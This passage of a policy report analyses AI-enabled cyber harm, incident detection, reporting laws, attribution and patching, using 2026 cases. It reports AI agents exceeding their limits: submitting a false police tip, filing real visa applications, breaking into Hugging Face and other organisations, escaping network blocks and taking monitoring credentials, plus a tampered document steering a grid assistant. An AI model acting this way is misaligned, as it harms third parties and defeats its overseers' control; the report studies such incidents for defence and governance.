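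The multiplication is valid because *g* and *e* are each the chance of failure given that the earlier layers have already failed. An assessor who measures each layer's failure rate separately and multiplies the results is assuming that the failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much that assumption can matter. If ten protections each fail 10 per cent of the time, all ten fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if their failures always coincide.

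Even partial correlation between layers can greatly raise the chance that they all fail together. Suppose three layers each fail 10 per cent of the time, and half of those failures come from a shared cause, such as a long power cut. All three then fail together about 5 per cent of the time, which is fifty times the 0.1 per cent expected if the failures were independent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not model such interactions, but they warn that a regional war or another catastrophe can weaken several layers at once. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two aircraft. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes that the usual separation between taxiing and take-off broke down.

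AI can itself be the shared cause. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if similar models write, defend and test the same software, they may all miss the same flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this concern, finding that models often gave the same wrong answer and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A hospital that uses one model to screen its software and a closely related model to watch for intruders should not count them as two independent layers of defense.

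### How AI changes the terms

Models of AI misuse tend to leave response time out. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected yearly harm as the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm per success. Response time belongs in the last term. For harm that spreads exponentially, the two approaches combine as:

expected yearly harm = N × P × H₀ × exp(rT)

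where *N* is the number of attempts a year and *P* the chance that one succeeds. AI could raise either of these, and doubling one of them doubles the harm. Doubling the growth rate *r* does far more. In the fast country, it turns 1,280 compromised systems into about 164,000, well over the limit. To cancel the effect, the country would have to halve its response time.

More attempts can also slow the response, because teams can work on only so many cases at once. In the simplest queueing model, if a team can handle 10 incidents a day and 5 arrive each day, an incident takes an average of 0.2 days to resolve, including the wait. If 9 arrive each day, the average rises to 1 day, and at 9.9 it rises to 10 days. An assessor who measures *T* in a quiet month may therefore badly underestimate it for a busy one. Anterola and colleagues note that if AI attacks run without human operators, the number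 of attacks may depend on what the AI can do rather than on the number of attackers.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure from the Australian science agency CSIRO, concludes that AI leaves defenders less time to respond. It proposes judging whether an AI-enabled system is safe to deploy partly by the delay between detection and containment.

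Defenders can use AI too, which could shorten *T*. Anterola and colleagues assume no such benefit in their main estimate of $67.9 billion a year in extra harm from public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. If defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the harm from common attacks such as phishing, the estimate would fall to $30.7 billion. Both figures rest on the researchers' own assumptions, but the difference shows how much the estimate can depend on how defence is treated.

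However, a faster automated response can contain fewer attacks and disrupt innocent targets. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated the response to 73 attack cases. When a human reviewed every alert, defenders contained 32 cases, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. When an AI model could isolate suspects without human approval, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but defenders contained only 17 cases, partly because the model had dismissed some real attacks as harmless. Two of its 16 actions a day hit innocent targets, such as an engineer working on an incident. *OpenSec* (2026) found that somewhat older models also acted too readily, including one that began containment after investigating only 27 per cent of an episode. For a country with automated defence, an assessor should therefore enter a shorter *T* but also a lower chance that the response works, and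 add the damage from mistaken actions.

### From a test score to a growth rate

The model cannot be used to predict what growth rate a given capability will produce, but the rate can be calculated for Code-Red. Each infected machine probed about 10 addresses a second. About 360,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so each infected machine found a vulnerable one roughly every 20 minutes. At first, the number of infected machines therefore doubled about every 14 minutes. If owners had patched half of the vulnerable machines beforehand, the growth rate would have been half as high.

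For an attack in which AI agents use each compromised system to reach others, a similar rough calculation would be:

r = attempts per compromised system per day × share of targets that are vulnerable × chance that an attempt on a vulnerable target succeeds

A capability test helps estimate the chance of success and perhaps the number of attempts. The share of vulnerable targets depends on the deployment environment, so two countries facing the same AI system may differ in *r* as well as in *T*. The two-country example kept *r* equal only to isolate the effect of response time.

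Even the chance of success is hard to infer from a test. Anterola and colleagues take success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 from a simulated corporate network, where Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. They acknowledge that these figures do not directly estimate success against real organisations. Models also score higher when they are allowed more computing power, so the score depends partly on the tester's budget.

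Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to bridge this gap by asking nine cybersecurity experts to translate test scores into the terms of a risk model. The study relied on expert judgement because no objectively verifiable data link a score to a change in risk. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities of success. This makes *r* harder to estimate, because it depends on the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They also expect damage per attack to have a fat tail, meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the expected harm. Experts find such losses hard to estimate by intuition.

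Without predicting *r* from a test score, an assessor can still calculate *r** from the country's response time and ask for evidence that the harm would grow more slowly than that. The slow country would need good reason to believe that no harm the capability makes possible will double in less than 4.5 days. The obvious sources of evidence are past events of the same kind and measured times for patching software and detecting outbreaks. If such events have doubled in size within hours, or within minutes as Code-Red did, a 60-day response is too slow whatever the model's test score.

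## Noticing AI-enabled harm and tracing its source

Nobody can respond to a harm until someone notices it, and people often have to trace its source before they can stop it permanently. To estimate how long these steps take, an assessor can use some actual delays from a series of incidents in 2026, in which AI agents acted outside their instructions and affected real organisations.

### Three delays between an event and official action

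The detection delay runs from the event until somebody recognises it. The reporting delay runs from then until the victims or the authorities hear about it. The action delay runs from the report until officials act. A developer can shorten the detection delay by monitoring its models more closely, and a law with a deadline can shorten the reporting delay. The action delay depends mostly on officials' powers and staff.

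Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points to several delays in a case from Philadelphia. On the night of 18 July, the Anthropic model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the city's police a false tip about an unsolved murder, hinting that it had seen a suspect. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police 9 days after that, on 7 October. The police system had flagged the tip as spam, so no detective received it. If it had got through, detectives could have spent up to 81 days looking for a nonexistent witness.

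In another case, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic found these incidents in late September and told the department about them on 8 October, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The department had processed none of the applications.

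In a more serious incident, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

ABC News reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. In August it found a fourth break-in, which it reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

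| Event | Who noticed | Detection delay | Delay before the affected organisation heard from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Anthropic | 72 days | 9 days |
| Visa applications, May and August | Anthropic | 4 to 5 months for the first, 3 to 9 weeks for the others | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 8 days for OpenAI | 1 day |
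| Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests, the earliest in April | Anthropic | About 3 months for the earliest | About 4 days after Anthropic halted the tests |
| A fourth break-in, January | Anthropic | About 7 months | At most 6 weeks |

Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, is the only victim here known to have noticed the problem itself. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. Outside testers can also notice such problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the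 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The delays were long largely because of when people searched the records. A developer that searches its records every 90 days will find an incident an average of 45 days after it happens, plus the time the search takes. Even a daily search would be too slow for some harms. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model published a malicious software package that was available for only an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded it in that time.

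Even when monitoring works, the people who receive an alert can misjudge it. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, and a security tool raised an alert about related activity on 27 June. The staff on call decided the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI blocked the route the agents were using, but it restarted the tests on 7 July and the agents found another way out the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. OpenAI recognised a serious problem 22 days after the June alert. An assessor should therefore ask a developer both when the first signal appeared and when it recognised the incident.

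Officials acted quickly in some cases and slowly in others. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, demanded disclosure and repairs on the day Anthropic briefed it. (Since autumn 2026, US official documents have used "super intelligence" or "SI" to mean AI.) Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about five weeks after the company's public disclosure. The activity had already stopped by then, so these delays did little harm. If an attack were still spreading, such delays would add directly to the response time.

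### Why a low incident count can mislead

The number of known incidents depends on how many occur and on what share of them people detect:

known incidents = actual incidents × share detected

Suppose country A detects 80 per cent of incidents and knows of 40, while country B detects 10 per cent and knows of 10. A has had about 50 incidents and B about 100, although B's published record shows a quarter as many as A's.

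A review can miss incidents if it leaves out relevant records, as Anthropic's first search did. That search examined about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins, but it left out some transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including the one with the January break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, from which an automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found all four break-ins and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's own records contain no other comparable break-ins, though it depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of itself.

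The total for less serious events is far higher. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm in the real world, and some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. The figure therefore can't be compared with the handful of break-ins, but it shows how much the count depends on the definition of an incident.

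An assessor can estimate the share detected in two ways. One is to plant harmless test events and see how many the monitors catch. The other is to have two teams search the same records independently. If one team finds 30 incidents and the other 40, with 12 in common, the estimated total is:

30 × 40 / 12 = 100

The teams have found 58 different incidents between them, so about 42 remain unknown. This method underestimates the total if both teams tend to miss the same incidents, as two similar AI models might, because their lists then overlap too much.

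Incident counts are least reliable for recent months. If incidents typically take 72 days to come to light, most of those from the past two months have not been counted yet. The average delay among known incidents is also too low, because it leaves out the incidents that take longest to discover.

### What reporting laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU's Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that sign it.

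| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents, under definitions broadly similar to California's | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning that the model was involved |
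| | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |
| | Deaths | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under all three sets of rules, the deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that takes seven months to notice one and then reports it promptly has met its deadline. The laws can therefore shorten the reporting delay but do little about the detection delay, which was longer for nearly every incident in 2026. The EU deadline also depends on attribution, because it starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved.

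The incident at Hugging Face fell outside California's rules altogether. State officials said that it did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for a research organisation on AI governance. The definition in SB 53 probably explains why. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's trained parameters, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or bodily injury
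- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The agents injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Only the clause on deception might have applied, and only if officials found both deception aimed at OpenAI and a materially higher catastrophic risk. A law like this mainly requires reports of disasters, so an intrusion that reveals the same weakness without hurting anyone may go unreported. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing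 of the lessons with other developers.

In October, the Super Intelligence Force made a broader demand, telling all AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and saying this was "not optional". Its statement did not explain how the demand would be enforced or what penalties a company that failed to disclose would face. Until officials settle this, an assessor should not assume that the demand has shortened reporting delays.

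### The federal guidance on control incidents

The US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more detailed, voluntary guidance that month. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

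The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and they limit the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

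Control incidents are defined by their source, an AI system, and cybersecurity incidents by their target, a computer system or information, so the intrusion at Hugging Face was both. The visa applications were a control incident but not a conventional cyberattack, since the model used a public form. The false tip is harder to classify because the model's instructions did not forbid submitting forms. It counts as a control incident only if inventing a witness breaks an implicit policy and is significant enough. If a criminal tells a model to attack a company, the attack is not a control incident, however much damage it does.

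The guidance groups ten practices into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit what agents can reach; train and organise staff to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test the monitors and secure them |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
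| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

Some of the preparation would have helped in the 2026 cases. The guidance advises organisations to define in advance what counts as an incident and how to judge its severity. Doing so might have given OpenAI's on-call staff a clear reason to stop the test in June. The guidance also advises setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the developer. Securing the monitors matters because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for part of the company's monitoring system.

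The guidance does not specify who must look for harm when several organisations share a test. Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests that an outside partner had built. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs from those tests and who was responsible for reviewing them. NIST announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) that it plans further work on dividing responsibilities between developers, deployers and users.

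### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI published its brief a few weeks before the federal guidance and addressed it to lawmakers. It recommends that they:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions
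5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. encourage candid, early reports by piloting "safe harbour" arrangements, which give limited legal protection to those who report
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry

Covering training, evaluation and internal use would include all the incidents in the first table, none of which involved a customer using a released product. Preserving data would help with old incidents, since Anthropic could find January's break-in in August only because it still had the transcripts. The list does not include a duty to search records regularly, though such a duty would probably shorten the months-long delays more than any reporting deadline.

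If companies reported every near miss, an agency with a few dozen staff could receive tens of thousands of reports, and urgent ones could wait behind trivial ones. A workable rule would require companies to report serious near misses immediately and the rest as periodic totals. That rule would depend on agreed severity scores, which the federal guidance lists as future work.

### Candid reports and legal liability

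A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Engineers elsewhere can learn from that admission, and a lawyer can quote it in court. OpenAI received Alabama's subpoena the week it published the report, and other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. An AI safety group has also sued the company over the incident.

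A company that expects this treatment has reason to write less down, search its records less thoroughly and describe its failures vaguely. The most diligent company may look the worst, since it finds and publishes more. Protecting those who report failures can also do harm, because a reckless developer might avoid the consequences by confessing first and leave its victims with the losses.

US pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, through a confidential system that NASA runs, can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect prompt reports of near misses while leaving victims free to sue over actual harm. California offers weaker protection by exempting incident reports from public-records requests, which does not necessarily keep them out of court.

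Confidentiality makes harm harder for outsiders to assess. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but outsiders must largely rely on the company's own description of the harm as minimal. A regulator or independent investigator with access to the full record could check that description without making the record public.

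### Establishing which AI, operator or person was responsible

Attribution involves up to four questions: whether AI was involved, which model was used, which operator ran it, and which person or group was behind the operator. An investigator may be able to answer only some of them. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were.

Deciding whether AI was involved is harder than it may seem, because ordinary automated tools also work fast and through the night. Suppose investigators see a pattern of activity that appears in 90 per cent of attacks by AI agents and in 10 per cent of other attacks. If one attack in five uses AI agents, the chance that this one did is:

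(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69 per cent

That may be enough to decide where to look next, but not to accuse anyone. Investigators can draw on four main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can establish | Main weakness | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer logs of prompts, outputs and actions | The developer | Which model acted, in which session, and often on whose instructions | Outsiders cannot search them, and the developer may not know what to look for | The developer has none; any logs belong to whoever runs the model |
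| Account records, such as payments and network addresses | The developer or cloud provider | The operator, and sometimes the person | Attackers use stolen identities or resellers | Only a cloud provider may have them |
| Agent identifiers, which label an agent's traffic | The websites and services it contacts | The operator, almost at once | An agent or its operator may leave them out | The operator can remove them |
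| Intrusion forensics, from traces on the victim's systems | The victim | What happened, when, and sometimes whether AI was involved | It rarely shows which model or person was responsible | Unchanged, and often the only evidence left |

The Hugging Face case required two of these. Hugging Face had traces of the attack and OpenAI had logs of its agents' activity, but neither was enough by itself. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the companies made the link almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. With a standing channel between them, the two companies might have made the link four days earlier, when Hugging Face announced the attack.

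Agent identifiers could make tracing much faster. If the false tip submitted through the Philadelphia police website had carried a reliable label, the police could have contacted Anthropic the next morning. But an agent that is evading its controls may also evade its label, so the operator needs to attach the label outside the agent's reach, for instance at a network gateway that all its traffic must pass through. The federal guidance already recommends a monitored gateway for other reasons.

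When misuse is deliberate, investigators also have to work out who ordered it. The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* reported that in mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign. Anthropic's account, published that November, attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the scale of the operation while banning accounts and warning victims.

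Anthropic could be nearly certain about the model and the user accounts, because the attackers used its own service. It inferred the link to a government from other evidence, little of which outsiders could check from the public report. Confidence can fall quickly when each step depends on the ones before it. If an investigator is 90 per cent sure that AI was involved and, assuming each earlier step is right, 90 per cent sure of the model, 80 per cent sure of the operator and 60 per cent sure of the person, the full attribution has only about a 39 per cent chance of being right. An assessor should ask for a separate level of confidence at each step.

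If the same group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, neither Anthropic nor any other developer would have had activity to notice or accounts to ban. Each of the 30 organisations would have seen only its own part of the campaign. Cloud providers might have held some records, but only if the group had rented their machines. Detecting and attributing misuse of an open-weight model thus depends mostly on the victims, who noticed little in the 2026 cases. An assessor should assume longer delays for such a model, even in a country that has responded well to misuse of models that developers run themselves.

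### Which responses need attribution

Victims can do most containment and repair without knowing who or what caused the harm. A developer can suspend an account on reasonable suspicion, without identifying the person behind it. But correcting a faulty model requires knowing which model was at fault.

Sanctions and prosecution need much more. To impose sanctions, a government must link the attack to a state, company or person with enough confidence to defend the decision publicly. Prosecutors must get a particular defendant into court and prove the case beyond reasonable doubt.

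Deterrence depends on what potential attackers expect. A person who weighs gains against losses will hold back only if:

chance of identification and punishment × penalty > expected gain

If an attack would bring in $100,000 and the penalty is as bad as losing $1 million, the chance of punishment must exceed 10 per cent to deter the attacker. Attackers whose own government protects them may face almost no penalty even when they have been identified. When an AI agent acts without instructions, there is no instigator to deter, but tracing its actions to the developer still matters because liability gives the developer a reason to invest in better controls.

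Attribution can also help stop the harm. Hugging Face contained the attack on its own systems without knowing the source, but the agents were still gaining access to more of OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. OpenAI, which controlled the agents, took its first containment measures the next day, once it had linked this activity to the intrusion.

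## Containing harm and repairing exposed systems

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because it was running them. But in most attacks, several organisations each control only part of what has to be stopped or repaired.

### Who can stop what

| Who | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model (one that runs on machines the developer controls) | Suspend an account, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model | Close a break-in that has already happened, or stop the attacker switching to another model |
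| Cloud provider | Cut off the machines an attacker rents | Reach an attacker who moves to another provider or owns the machines |
| Software maintainer | Write and publish a fix | Install it on other people's systems |
| Hosting company or equipment vendor | Install the fix for customers, or build it into a product update | Protect customers who run their own servers or ignore updates |
| Operator, such as a hospital | Disconnect systems, install fixes, remove intruders, restore data | Repair the suppliers it depends on |

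Withdrawing a hosted model is more disruptive than suspending one account because it can cut off every user at once, including hospitals and security teams that rely on it. Those users need a way to work without it. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity-grid operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant consults, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe action, and a hurried employee accepts it. Diagnosis then takes longer because nobody has settled whether the vendor or the operator is responsible. They recommend limiting in advance what the assistant can access, requiring human approval for some actions and keeping a way to undo them.

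Developers cannot recall an open-weight model. They can delete the download page, but people who already have the trained parameters can copy them, run them on their own machines and retrain the model to remove its refusals. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that prevention alone is unreliable after such a release. It describes careful filtering of the training data, which a developer has to do before release, as the hardest safeguard to remove. It puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones, depending on the capability.

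A cloud provider may still be able to cut off somebody who runs an open-weight model on rented machines. Otherwise only the defenders can respond, so an estimate of response time for such a model should include only the time they need to isolate systems, install fixes and recover.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, which could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). But PHP's small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years, so AI was not the only route to its discovery, according to Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem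 reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

The emergency unfolded over less than two weeks:

- 17 October: One of Amazon's decoy servers, which exist to attract attackers, received the earliest known attempt to use the flaws. They were still secret, and Amazon could not say how the attacker had learned of them. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collected this and other companies' statements.
- 20 October: Word of the flaws had leaked, and the maintainers announced that fixes would follow the next day. The EU institutions' security team advised organisations to prepare to patch immediately or else consider isolating internet-facing applications, in CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026).
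- 21 October: Amazon saw the first demonstration attack code at about 02:00 UTC. The maintainers released the fixes at 13:30, according to Rijo (2026), in *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code*, and the US National Security Agency urged people to take unpatched systems offline. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, recounted.
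- 22 October: Officials in several countries still knew of no confirmed break-ins, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*.
- 23–24 October: Attackers broke into 24 firewalls, the devices that guard a network's edge, as Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported. On 24 October, attackers also ran commands on a security researcher's decoy servers.
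- 26 October: The US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited flaws and gave federal civilian agencies until 29 October to fix them.
- 29 October: The security company GreyNoise had by now seen at least six successful attacks.

The firewall break-ins came two or three days after the fixes and at least five days before the federal deadline, so an agency could have met the deadline and still patched too late. Firewall owners also wait longer for the PHP fix, because the vendor must first build it into an update for its own product.

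Dream, the security company that found the firewall campaign, attributes it to a Chinese group that used AI tools. The attackers narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and got into 24 of them. (Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) counts 25 machines.) On 22 of the 24, they only installed a backdoor. A later update would fix the original flaw but might not remove the backdoor.

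### Why nobody reported mass exploitation

The flaws turned out to be hard to exploit. Dozens of experts said that most attacks would have to be tailored to the target. Tsai quotes one explanation that the attack works on a quiet test machine but seldom on a busy website, where other visitors' requests disturb the conditions it needs. The security company Wiz found no public attack code that worked against arbitrary servers. This gave defenders extra days, and many used them well. The hosting company DreamHost, for example, had patched its entire network by 22 October.

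It is difficult to tell how much the response limited the number of break-ins. Suppose attackers try a million servers once each, and 10 per cent are still unpatched. If the attack works on one in 1,000 unpatched servers, they break into 100. If it works on half, they break into 50,000. The defenders patched equally fast in both cases, so a low number of break-ins does not show that they would cope with an easier attack.

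The count of break-ins is unreliable. Decoys like those described in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) record attempts but can't show whether an attack would have succeeded. The decoys that attackers did get into on 24 October had a setup that favours the attack, so they don't show how often it would work elsewhere. Greig's *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (2026) reports that two large security firms, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, announced successful attacks and then retracted the claims. CISA's list doesn't confirm break-ins either, because the agency counts attempts as exploitation.

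Some damage may also come later. Wiz's partners had privately built attacks that worked against a variety of targets. Stolen credentials can also remain useful long after the flaw is gone. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) described a breach at a European government body that showed signs of AI agents, in which attackers reached scrambled passwords and the secrets behind its login codes.

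Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted. Given what people knew at the time, the precautions look reasonable, because the vulnerability was public, no fix existed, and nobody could yet be sure how difficult the attack would be. A site that shut down for a few hours accepted a small, certain loss to avoid a possible takeover. The answer would be different for a hospital system if shutting it down put patients at risk.

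The maintainers were much slower with the next problem. Two days after the emergency fixes, somebody made a related flaw public, but it did not get an emergency patch (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*). Nearly four weeks later, the fix had still not been released (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). An estimate of PHP's response time based only on the October emergency would be one day, which is the best case.

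### From disclosure to attack, and from disclosure to repair

Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it corrects, so organizations may have to install the fix before attackers learn to exploit the flaw. WordPress, the most widely used software for running websites, released an emergency fix on Friday 17 July 2026, and attacks began about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). An office that installed the fix on Monday morning would have been exposed all weekend.

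Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a fix is available. On 28 April 2026, the maintainer of cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies use to manage websites, published a fix for a serious login flaw. The hosting company KnownHost had seen attempts to use the flaw as early as 23 February, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). cPanel's own account, *CVE-2026-41940* (2026), puts the response at about 28 hours, counted from when the maintainer confirmed a report of the flaw. Both accounts can be right, but an assessor who wants the total response time needs to count from February.

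These three emergencies drew attention because they were severe, so they don't show the typical time from disclosure to attack. Many flaws are never exploited. The repair times, such as the Moody's median of 87 days and the British public-sector medians of 8 and 32 days, come from broader samples. The first attack on a severe flaw can come within hours of the fix's release or weeks before it, while a typical repair takes weeks or months.

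Repairs go fastest where a few companies maintain many systems. After the cPanel fix, the number of probably compromised internet addresses fell from 44,000 on 30 April to about 2,000 on 4 May as the large hosting providers finished patching, according to webhosting.today (2026). cPanel later said that over 98 per cent of servers were running an updated version.

Updating software doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. KnownHost's chief executive urged anyone who had left cPanel open to the internet during those 64 days to treat the system as potentially compromised and investigate it. Patching figures leave out this work, so an organisation should report both how long it took to close the flaw and how long it took to confirm that nobody got in or that any intruder is gone.

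### The slowest organisations

Hospitals and water utilities can't easily stop work to install an update. Thapa and colleagues report that critical infrastructure runs continuously, depends on old equipment and leaves little time for testing. A faulty update to a pump controller or a patient monitor can also do harm, so some caution about updating is sensible. Schools and small local governments, by contrast, may have no security specialist. Alspach (2026) notes in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that an organisation's ability to respond quickly to the PHP emergency may have varied substantially with its size.

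An organisation also has to know which systems it has. CISA told organisations to list every system running PHP, but Greig found it unclear how many such systems the federal government itself has. A small town is unlikely to have a better count, particularly when PHP is hidden inside firewalls and other equipment.

Some systems never get repaired. Webb (2026), in *PHP Core RCE Zero Day CVE-2026-109618/109619 Critical Fix*, estimated that about 884,000 machines run unsupported versions of PHP that would get no fix. OffSeq lists corrected source code for three older versions, but this helps only owners who know how to use it. A median repair time calculated from completed repairs leaves out machines that are never repaired.

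To see how much the slowest organisations can matter, suppose 1,000 organisations share a flaw and each has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in every day until it installs the fix.

| Group | Number | Days to fix | Chance of a break-in | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 900 | 5 | 4.9% | 44 |
| Slow | 100 | 200 | 86.6% | 87 |

The slow tenth accounts for two thirds of the break-ins, although the median repair time is only 5 days. Halving the fast group's repair time would prevent about 22 break-ins and lower the median to 2.5 days. Cutting the slow group's repair time to 30 days would prevent about 61 but leave the median unchanged. A government that judged its progress by the median would therefore choose the first improvement, even though the second would prevent more break-ins.

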